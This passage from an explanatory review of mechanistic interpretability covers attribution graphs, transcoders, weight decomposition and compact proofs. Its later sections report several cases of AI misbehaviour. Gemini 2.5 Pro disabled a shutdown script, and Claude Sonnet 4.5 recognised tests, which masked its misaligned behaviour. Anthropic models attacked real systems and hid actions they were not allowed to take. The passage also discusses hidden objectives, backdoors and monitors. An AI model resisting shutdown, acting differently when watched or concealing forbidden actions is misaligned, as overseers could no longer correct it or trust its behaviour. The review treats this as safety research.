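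A 50% match is too low for explaining particular answers, so the researchers build a corrected substitute for each prompt. They add an error term wherever the transcoder's output differs from the real MLP's, and they freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at their values from the original model's run. The substitute's output is then identical to the original model's, but this isn't evidence that the two work the same way, because the error terms guarantee the agreement.

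The result is an attribution graph, whose nodes are active features, input tokens, error terms and possible outputs. Because attention and normalisation are frozen, features affect one another linearly, and an edge's weight is the source node's activation multiplied by a fixed number. A feature's total input is the sum of its incoming edge weights. The full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and keeps about 80% of the behaviour the graph explained.

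### What attribution graphs leave out

Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so an output cannot be traced back past any error term that contributed to it. In one example, a user asks for malware in oddly capitalised, misspelt words, and the model refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the user's words are error terms, so the graph cannot show what triggered the refusal.

With attention frozen, the graph can't show why information moved from one place to another. For the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku connects the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally" but omits the search for a token that followed "Aunt", which is the interesting part of an induction head. When the model picks 1945 from three possible dates for the end of the Second World War, the graph shows it copying the letter B but not how it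 identified the right date. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, even if the answer depends on those features having been switched off.

Ameisen and colleagues therefore treat the graphs as hypotheses and test them on the original model. They compared each feature's calculated influence on later features in the graph with the effect of ablating that feature in the model. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly.

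The researchers also made the same change in the substitute and the original model and compared the effects. One layer later, the resulting changes pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. In their case studies, changing features usually had the expected effect. These checks were coarse, however, because they typically changed several features together, tried different layers and used the layer with the largest effect.

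Researchers at several organisations have since replicated and extended the work, according to Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath. Replication helps to show that the method produces similar graphs when other researchers use it, but does not settle whether the transcoder and the model use the same mechanism.

### A transcoder that memorises when the model does not

Olah showed how the two can come apart, using a network that computes the absolute value of each of its inputs:

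yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

Each output depends on only one input. A transcoder trained on varied examples recovers this solution. Olah then made one example unusually common, with 1 in its first three places and 0 everywhere else. Even when this example made up only 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a feature that detected the whole example and produced its entire output.

The penalty on active features explains why. The original method needs three active features for the repeated input, while the memorised method needs only one. Suppose that one feature computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2) and writes the result to all three outputs. For (1, 1, 1), it correctly gives (1, 1, 1). For (0.9, 1, 1), it gives (0.9, 0.9, 0.9) on its own, but the network gives (0.9, 1, 1).

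To address this, Olah suggests comparing the transcoder's Jacobian with the original's. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output responds to a small change in each input. In the original, changing x₁ affects only y₁, but the memorised feature makes y₂ and y₃ change as well. Penalising this difference removed the memorised feature, although some remaining features were slightly off. Olah presents the note as very preliminary. A transcoder could partly avoid the penalty by using features that have large weights but are barely active. An exact match may also be undesirable in a real model, where superposition would add small effects unrelated to the main mechanism.

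### Rewriting two steps as one

A further problem with cross-layer transcoders is that their features can skip layers, so their graphs can leave out interactions between features. Ameisen and colleagues found an example with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". With a separate transcoder for each layer, features for Copenhagen activate features for Denmark, and the two then reinforce each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph is easier to read but omits this interaction.

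*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) demonstrates the problem in a network whose mechanism is known because the researchers set the weights by hand. It has four inputs, each 1 or −1, and decides whether a differs from b and c also differs from d. The first layer computes

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)
g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

so e or f is 1 if the first pair differs, and g or h is 1 if the second pair does. The second layer combines them:

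i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

A single layer could compute the same answer directly from the inputs. The neuron ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3) is 1 only when a and c are 1 and b and d are −1. Three similar neurons, with the signs of one or both pairs reversed, cover the other cases where the answer is 1. The table compares this shortcut with the real network.

| Inputs a, b, c, d | e, f, g, h | Network's answer | Shortcut's answer |
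|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, −1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −1, 1, −1, with e set to 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The shortcut gives the right answer for all 16 possible inputs and for every fractional input between −1 and 1, so testing on new inputs in that range would not expose it. Only an intervention on the intermediate values does, as in the last row.

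The cross-layer transcoder learned a shortcut of this kind. It reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly with eight features in the first layer and none in the second. Four of the eight features each detected one of the input combinations with the answer 1, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. Transcoders trained separately for each layer kept the two steps because their first-layer features could not write the second layer's output.

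The training penalty favours the shortcut because it rises only a little when an already active feature writes to more layers. In Anthropic's version, the penalty depends on the combined length of everything a feature writes. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2, while four separate features that each write one of those vectors have lengths that add up to 4. Matching the activations after every layer does not prevent the shortcut, because the shortcut also reproduces those activations.

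The evidence from language models is less direct. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while per-layer transcoders trained together on the same data had active features spread fairly evenly across layers. In Google's Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the contributions in the cross-layer graphs came from the first two layers.

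The two methods also gave different accounts of how Gemma completes a phrase from the MIT software licence, "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", with "sell". The per-layer graph included general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Suppressing them made the model write "selling" instead, and had much the same effect in an invented licence. The features responded to 11 of 20 new prompts containing such lists and to none of 20 controls. The researchers found no equivalent features in the cross-layer graph, which made the completion look like pure memorisation.

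The steering results are good evidence that the verb features affect Gemma's output. But nobody knows Gemma's true circuit, and the per-layer transcoders could also show some steps that Gemma doesn't take. The researchers would prefer to put a separate penalty on what a feature writes to each layer, which would remove the discount. In an informal trial on Qwen 3 models, this made little difference to how the active features were spread across layers.

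### Splitting up the original weights

Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid these problems by dividing the model's own weights into simpler parts that add up to the original. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced a method called APD, which took a lot of compute to run and was sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced it with SPD, which tests the parts by ablating them at random. VPD, the 2026 method that split a four-layer language model into about 10,000 working parts, adds adversarial ablation.

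Many different sets of parts can add up to the same matrix. For example, a matrix that copies two numbers unchanged can be split into one part that copies the first number and another that copies the second, or into one part that handles what the numbers have in common and another that handles their difference. VPD chooses between such splits by looking for simple parts and trying to minimize how many the model needs on any input. A second network estimates how much each part matters at each token.

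Bushnaq and colleagues found that an average of 205 parts mattered at each token, about 2% of the total. The table shows how well the model predicts text when different parts run. The last column gives the point in the original model's training at which it predicted text equally well.

| Parts running | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All the parts | 2.72 | 82% |
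| Parts that matter, with the others at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the parts that matter | 2.94 | 12% |

All the parts together come close to matching the original model, but running only the parts that supposedly matter loses much of what the model learned late in training. Some of the other parts must therefore contribute, at least in combination.

VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did for the same number of active parts. This advantage disappeared when the researchers trained both kinds of method for the same objective, though VPD performed better on tests that differed from its training. VPD can also split attention blocks, which transcoders do not, and the researchers used it to find computations spread over several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues say the approach is more or less ready for larger models, but acknowledge that it would have trouble separating circuits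 that are active on every token.

Results on larger models have so far been poor. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied VPD to one weight matrix in each of three models. They gave a language model four texts that activated one part and a fifth that activated a different part, and asked it to find the odd one out. It chose correctly 37% of the time for parts from GPT-2 small, 20% for Gemma 2 2B and 22% for Qwen 3 8B. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

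Their own method, ASPD, scored 68%, 62% and 57%. It links each part of the weights to a feature in the activations, and trains the parts to reproduce the matrix's output instead of relying on effects on the model's final output. In Qwen 3 8B, removing the parts linked to a chosen feature was 6.7 times as selective as removing random parts, compared with 0.9 times for VPD. Applied to all of GPT-2 small, ASPD also found parts of the heads in the indirect object identification circuit. Deleting two of them from the weights largely stopped an S-inhibition head from attending where it should.

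ASPD achieves these results by dropping two of VPD's requirements: that the parts add up to the original weights, and that unused parts be removable in any combination. Cao and colleagues describe a transcoder as a special case of their framework. ASPD's parts may be easier to label than VPD's, but the objection that a substitute can match the model's outputs by computing them differently also applies to ASPD.

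### Sparse Weight Decomposition

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replace a dense weight matrix W with the product of two sparse matrices, A and B. Between them sits a row of intermediate units, each of which reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method chooses A and B to minimise the average of

‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of the activations h that the matrix receives, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero weights. Researchers can then ablate the units and search for circuits in the usual way.

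For one matrix in GPT-2 small, this method produced a close replacement after a few thousand tokens, while transcoders and a modified VPD needed about a million. At equal loss, its circuits for four standard tasks also had fewer edges. The same held for one matrix in Qwen3.5-27B. Two exact factorisations of the GPT-2 matrix into dense factors needed more edges, so the reduction came from the sparse connections and not from factorising alone.

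When all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small were replaced, the small errors accumulated and the loss was 3.90. The team then finetuned the nonzero weights, which lowered the loss to 3.44. A model they had trained with sparse weights from the start, with the same number of nonzero weights, reached 3.45 but used about 140 times as many tokens. About a third of the weights were nonzero here, so the comparison provides little evidence about OpenAI's most readable models, which are far sparser. The finetuning objective was also to predict text well, not to match GPT-2, so it did not favor keeping GPT-2's mechanisms.

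Yan and colleagues warn that the factors are not unique. Different data, starting points or sparsity limits can produce different units, and therefore different circuits. They also measure a circuit's sufficiency as a share of the replacement model's performance, not the original model's. A perfect score would show that the circuit reproduces the replacement's behavior on that task, even where the replacement and the original disagree.

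One of their experiments does test the original weights. For the prompt "The opposite of up is", they made a small edit to GPT-2's own matrix, using the pattern that one unit responds to. The edit raised the logit of "down" relative to "left" by 0.22 and barely affected seven unrelated prompts. But the researchers chose the edit's output themselves, so its success supports their account of what the unit responds to, not of what it contributes.

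## Understanding a model compared with having a faithful account of it

A printout of all a network's weights is a perfectly faithful account of the network. With enough time, someone could use it to calculate every activation and output exactly by hand. But the printout does not explain why the model closes a list with two brackets instead of one.

A false account of a model can also predict its answers well. Someone who believes that OpenAI's bracket model counts nesting depth will predict its answers correctly on most ordinary prompts. The model actually averages over the text, but the mistake shows only on prompts with long lists or stray brackets.

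Faithfulness depends on how an account relates to a model. Understanding also depends on the people who have the account and what they can do with it, so researchers need separate evidence to claim that they understand a model.

### The microprocessor study

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied the standard methods of brain research to the MOS 6502, a 1970s chip used in the Apple I computer. Enthusiasts had already reconstructed its wiring from photographs. A simulator reproduced all 3,510 transistors, so the researchers could record any of them at any moment and disable any of them. They treated the start-up of three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours.

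They first disabled each transistor in turn. In 1,565 cases all three games still started, and in 1,560 none did. The remaining 385 transistors were needed to start some games but not others. These transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, and one game happened to need an operation that the others could start without. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might have wrongly concluded that some transistors were specific to Donkey Kong.

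The other methods did little better. The activity of some transistors correlated with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although those transistors have no special role in producing brightness. A statistical method for finding patterns of shared activity picked out the chip's clock signal, but nobody could have worked out from these results that the chip has registers, an arithmetic unit and an instruction decoder. Jonas and Kording could tell that the methods had failed because engineers had designed the chip and knew how it worked.

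Circuit researchers can also record and change anything in a network, and a "Donkey Kong transistor" would pass their necessity test on the Donkey Kong task. But the comparison is inexact. Circuit researchers also ablate parts in combination, test for sufficiency and patch between closely matched prompts. In addition, the chip ran programs stored outside it, so much of the difference between Donkey Kong and Pitfall was never in its transistors, whereas a trained network's weights contain most of what it has learned. The study shows that full access and a set of reasonable analyses can fail to produce understanding, but not that better experiments would also fail.

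The engineers' own account leaves out nearly everything about individual transistors. A programmer who knows what the registers and the arithmetic unit do can predict a program's result without thinking about transistors.

### What philosophers require

Philosophers disagree about how much an explanation may leave out or distort. Carl Craver argued in *Explaining the Brain* (2007) that explaining a phenomenon means describing the parts of the mechanism behind it, what they do, and how they are organised. On his view, a model that merely reproduces the phenomenon describes how it could work, not how it actually works.

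Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, made this a requirement with two conditions. The variables in an explanatory model must correspond to parts, activities or organisational features of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between those variables must correspond to causal relations between the parts. The model may leave out detail, but anything the explanation relies on must exist in the mechanism. Causal abstraction formalises much the same idea.

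Catherine Elgin and Henk de Regt give more weight to what an account enables people to do. In *True Enough* (2017), Elgin argues that some falsehoods help people understand. The ideal gas law treats molecules as points that do not attract one another. No such gas exists, but the law makes it clearer why heating a sealed container raises the pressure than a description of every molecule would. In *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017), de Regt proposes that a theory is intelligible to a scientist if that scientist can see its typical consequences without calculating them exactly. By this test, a printout of the weights is unintelligible to everyone, and a circuit diagram may be intelligible to one researcher but not to another.

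The two views differ over simplifications such as the one in OpenAI's bracket diagram, which leaves out layer 3 and strengthens layer 2 to compensate. On Elgin's view, this simplification can be a useful falsehood because it makes the averaging easier to see. Craver and Kaplan could accept it if layer 3 only amplifies the signal for nesting depth, but not if layer 3 also affects the answer in another way.

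A convenient but false account of a model may be harmless for one purpose and harmful for another. For example, the cross-layer transcoder that merged two steps into one can be relied on to predict its small network's outputs, but not the effect of changing an intermediate value.

Several recent papers apply this philosophy to neural networks. In *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Kästner and Crook side with the mechanists, arguing that explaining an AI system piece by piece fails to show how the whole system works, and that safety requires this broader understanding. They recommend the coordinated strategies that life scientists use to discover how the parts of an organism work together.

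Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define the field as the search for explanations that are about the model itself, refer to things that really exist in it, describe causes and mechanisms, and could be shown to be wrong. They also argue that networks contain implicit explanations and that researchers can extract them. If this is right, there is a definite answer to how well an explanation fits a model.

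It is a separate question whether the implicit explanations exist in a form people can grasp. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) urge researchers to examine such assumptions as the field grows in influence.

### Predictions and edits

If understanding is something people can use, researchers can test it by giving people tasks. The simplest task is to predict what the model will do in a new situation. People have to make the prediction from the explanation without running the model, because otherwise anyone with a printout of the model could pass by computing its output.

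*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) suggests several tests of this kind. A researcher can look for the smallest change to a prompt that should stop an unwanted behaviour, write an input that should fool the model, or predict what an intervention will do. The paper adds that the result should not be stated only in the field's own concepts. For example, finding a feature that typically activates on texts resembling tests of the model is weaker evidence than seeing the model's behaviour change when researchers steer it with a vector made from such texts.

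Their own study of shutdown resistance shows that a useful understanding of a model's behaviour need not include the circuit that produces it. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. The researchers read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied.

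Being able to edit a model as intended is a second test of understanding, but people can pass it while understanding very little. In Anthropic's pre-release tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and the researchers had a highly incomplete understanding of what was happening inside the model.

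Knowing where a model stores a fact does not necessarily help researchers edit that fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used activation patching to find the layers that seemed to store particular facts in a language model, but the results were almost no help in choosing which layer to edit to change a fact. An edit is better evidence of understanding if the researcher also predicted which other behaviours would change and which would stay the same.

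### Measuring understanding by the length of a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a measure that does not depend on anyone's judgement. They try to prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy. They then measure the proof's length, defined as the computation needed to check it, and how close the bound is to the model's actual accuracy.

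Two extreme proofs of a model's accuracy require no understanding of the model. One runs the model on every possible input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes the most work. The other takes no work but guarantees only that the accuracy is at least 0%. A proof that is both short and informative has to use some regularity in how the model works, such as one that explains why its answers to thousands of inputs must all be correct.

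The models had one layer with a single attention head and no MLP block. In the main experiments, each model read four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. The head attends much more strongly to larger numbers and copies what it attends to.

An idealised version shows how this description shortens the proof. Suppose that each number's attention score equals its size, with an error of at most 0.2, and that the head copies perfectly. The answer is then right whenever the largest number gets more than half of the attention. If every other value in the sequence is smaller by at least 2, its score is lower by at least 1.6, so the largest number's share is at least

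1 / (1 + 3e^(−1.6)) ≈ 62%

If another number is only 1 below the largest, the guaranteed share falls to 38%, which is too low to prove that the model gets the sequence right, although it still might. About 93.9% of sequences contain no number one below the largest, so the proof guarantees 93.9% accuracy. It requires checking only 64 attention scores, whereas testing every sequence would mean running the model on 16.8 million of them.

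The guarantee also depends on how well the description fits. If the errors could be as large as 0.6, the next value would have to be at least 3 smaller, and the same proof would guarantee only 88.1%.

The real models required more complicated arguments. The number of cases below is only a rough guide to the amount of work, because each case also involves some calculation.

| Proof | Rough number of cases | Average guaranteed accuracy |
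|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 64⁴, or 16.8 million | 99.9% |
| Reduce the problem to sequences with at most three different numbers | 64³, or 262,000 | About 95% |
| Use worst-case bounds over pairs of numbers | 64², or 4,096 | About 82% |

Gross and colleagues created 102 strategies for proving a minimum accuracy for a model, and tested them on models trained from 151 random seeds. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. For the shortest kinds of proof they tried, the minimum accuracy they guaranteed was below 50%. For strategies that relied on a simplified description of the attention scores, the guarantee was tighter for models that fitted the description better.

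The main obstacle was small errors with no pattern. If a simplified description leaves 100 errors of 0.01 with random signs, they typically add up to about 0.1. A short proof cannot include a check of every sign, so it has to allow for a total of 1. These allowances multiply from one step of the model to the next, so the guarantee can become useless even though the description is nearly right.

A weak bound can therefore mean that the researchers misunderstood the model, that the model is messy, or that nobody has found the right mathematical argument. A computer could also find a short proof that no person can follow. But the method penalises both failures described at the start of this section, since a printout of the weights gives a very long proof and a false explanation gives a poor guarantee or no proof. The coset account of group multiplication failed in the second way.

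### Showing that a mechanism is present or absent

Many people want interpretability research to show that a model is safe, for example that it has no hidden goal and will not deceive its users. If researchers find a circuit that detects when the model is being tested and changes its answer, and the circuit passes the appropriate experiments, they have shown that this mechanism exists, which is important even if they understand little else about the model. To show that no such mechanism exists, they have to account for the whole model, because it could be in any part they left out.

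An explanation can score well on average and still miss rare mechanisms. A hidden mechanism that acts on one token in a million and raises the loss there by 10 would raise the average loss by only 0.00001. When OpenAI's researchers checked their simplification of layer 3 in the bracket model, the loss rose by 0.0007, which is 70 times as much. There is no reason to suspect that this increase reflects anything sinister, but it is large enough to include the effects of many rare mechanisms.

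Nobody has a complete account of even a fairly small language model. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer model, and when they ran only the parts identified as important, it became much worse at predicting text.

A search that finds nothing is still some evidence. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, deliberately trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded. Suppose that one model in ten has such an objective, and that an audit finds it 75% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After a clean audit, the probability of a hidden objective falls from 10% to

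(0.1 × 0.25) / (0.1 × 0.25 + 0.9) ≈ 2.7%

The 75% figure comes from four teams and one planted objective, so it may be far too high for an objective that arose in ordinary training or that a model could conceal.

There are also theoretical limits. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that someone who trains certain simple kinds of network can plant a backdoor that no efficient procedure can detect, even with full access to the weights. The proof assumes that certain problems are hard to compute. It concerns deliberate sabotage and doesn't imply that mechanisms learned in ordinary training are this hard to detect.

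Proofs about a model's behaviour are the right kind of claim for a safety guarantee, because they cover every input in a defined set. But a proof of 93.9% accuracy in the example above would still allow the model to do anything on about a million sequences, and a safety guarantee would have to cover those too.

Weight-sparse models make some narrower claims of absence easier to establish. If a neuron has no nonzero weight leading to a channel, it cannot write to that channel on any input. Researchers can list everything a part could affect by following all its outgoing connections, provided they also allow for normalisation. This shows where information cannot go, but it would not show that a model lacks a goal, because a goal might involve many parts that also have innocent uses.

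Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of using interpretability for safety. Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's interpretability team, said in an interview excerpted in *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* that he saw no realistic way to understand models well enough to give the robust guarantees some people want. Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025 for the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, summarised him as thinking that the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead".

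### Whether to aim for full reverse-engineering

Leo Gao, the lead author of OpenAI's work on weight-sparse models, still considers that vision worth pursuing. One of the two main reasons Gao gives in *an ambitious vision for interpretability* is that behaviour may not distinguish between important hypotheses, such as whether a model is cooperative or scheming against its developers. Gao compares understanding the mechanism to using a debugger, which lets a programmer see what a program is doing instead of guessing from scattered messages.

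The second reason is that future AI systems will probably differ from current ones. Without knowing why a safety method works, people can't tell when it will stop working. Those who understand the mechanism are more likely to foresee what would break it.

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) argue in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the goal itself is a mistake. They compare AI models to the weather and the brain, which scientists study through large-scale patterns instead of tracing every molecule or neuron. They doubt that anyone could reduce the behaviour of a leading model, whose weights take up terabytes, to a paragraph. If simple rules were enough, developers would not need such a large model. A shorter explanation also leaves out rare cases, where many safety risks arise.

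Hendrycks and Hiscott support this with examples from the field. A 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, took months to find a group of parts involved in one task, and those parts performed worse after a slight change in the task's format. Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that mattered to a classifier, but some barely changed when researchers replaced layers of the model with random values. They call the returns from mechanistic work "roughly nonexistent" and recommend studying patterns of activity across many neurons, an approach called representation engineering.

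The argument about size is strong against a short explanation of everything a model does, but weaker against a long, well-organised one. No programmer remembers all the code of an operating system, but programmers can find the part they need and understand it. Whether trained networks divide up this neatly is an empirical question. Cammarata is much more optimistic about this. He argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights, and that they should study networks' own neurons and circuits at scale with the help of AI agents.

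Google DeepMind's team gave up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal in 2025. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives several technical reasons. Superposition can extend across layers, self-repair obscures the results of ablation, and sparse autoencoders leave errors that show no sign of disappearing. Models also now do much of their work through long written reasoning and tool use, which makes the process to be explained far more complicated than a single prediction. The team acknowledges progress on models designed to be readable, but sees no sign that the compute these techniques require will fall enough to make them practical for the leading models. Gao and colleagues agree about the compute required, so here the two groups differ less about the facts than about how much can be learned from small models.

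The team describes ambitious work as one bet among several and doesn't call for it to end, but thinks most additional researchers would achieve more by working on concrete safety problems in modern models. Its members would judge every approach by its performance on tasks that stand in for those problems. They learned this partly from their own work on sparse autoencoders. They spent much of 2024 reducing approximation errors without knowing what size of error would be acceptable. When they tested the practical prediction that detectors built on sparse features would work better on unfamiliar data, it mostly proved false.

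One objection is that this standard could eliminate research that would prove useful later. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance how their theories would be useful. Another replied that most progress comes from modest improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that interpretability methods have to compete with simpler methods that do not require examining a model's internals. The work that scores well then survives, but it may not be the work that produced the most understanding. Gao's debugger comparison suggests one response: including tasks that cannot be solved from behaviour alone.

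OpenAI has also shown interest in outside work on the more ambitious approach. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or working with Goodfire in 2026, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research.

Anthropic had been the best-known supporter of full reverse-engineering. In an April 2025 essay, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that working out how models think and operate was of overriding importance. By December 2026, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), its interpretability team no longer focused mainly on breaking models into interpretable components and fully explaining how those components interact. The team was giving more attention to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18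 months, and to studying models at other levels of abstraction.

The stated reasons mostly concern urgency. Anthropic's models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take, and investigators need to know what led to such behaviour. The company also wants to catch misbehaviour as it happens and predict how training will affect alignment. Models are also doing more of their reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, and cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

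This last development complicates the case for starting with the simplest methods. DeepMind's researchers could explain Gemini's resistance to shutdown because its written reasoning made the confusion fairly obvious. If later models write down less of what determines their actions, such explanations will be harder to get without examining the models' internals. Anthropic is responding by developing monitors that read activations directly. A monitor can catch some misbehaviour without a full account of the model. But when it raises no alarm, its users need to know how often it would have caught the misbehaviour if it had been there, just as they would after a clean audit.
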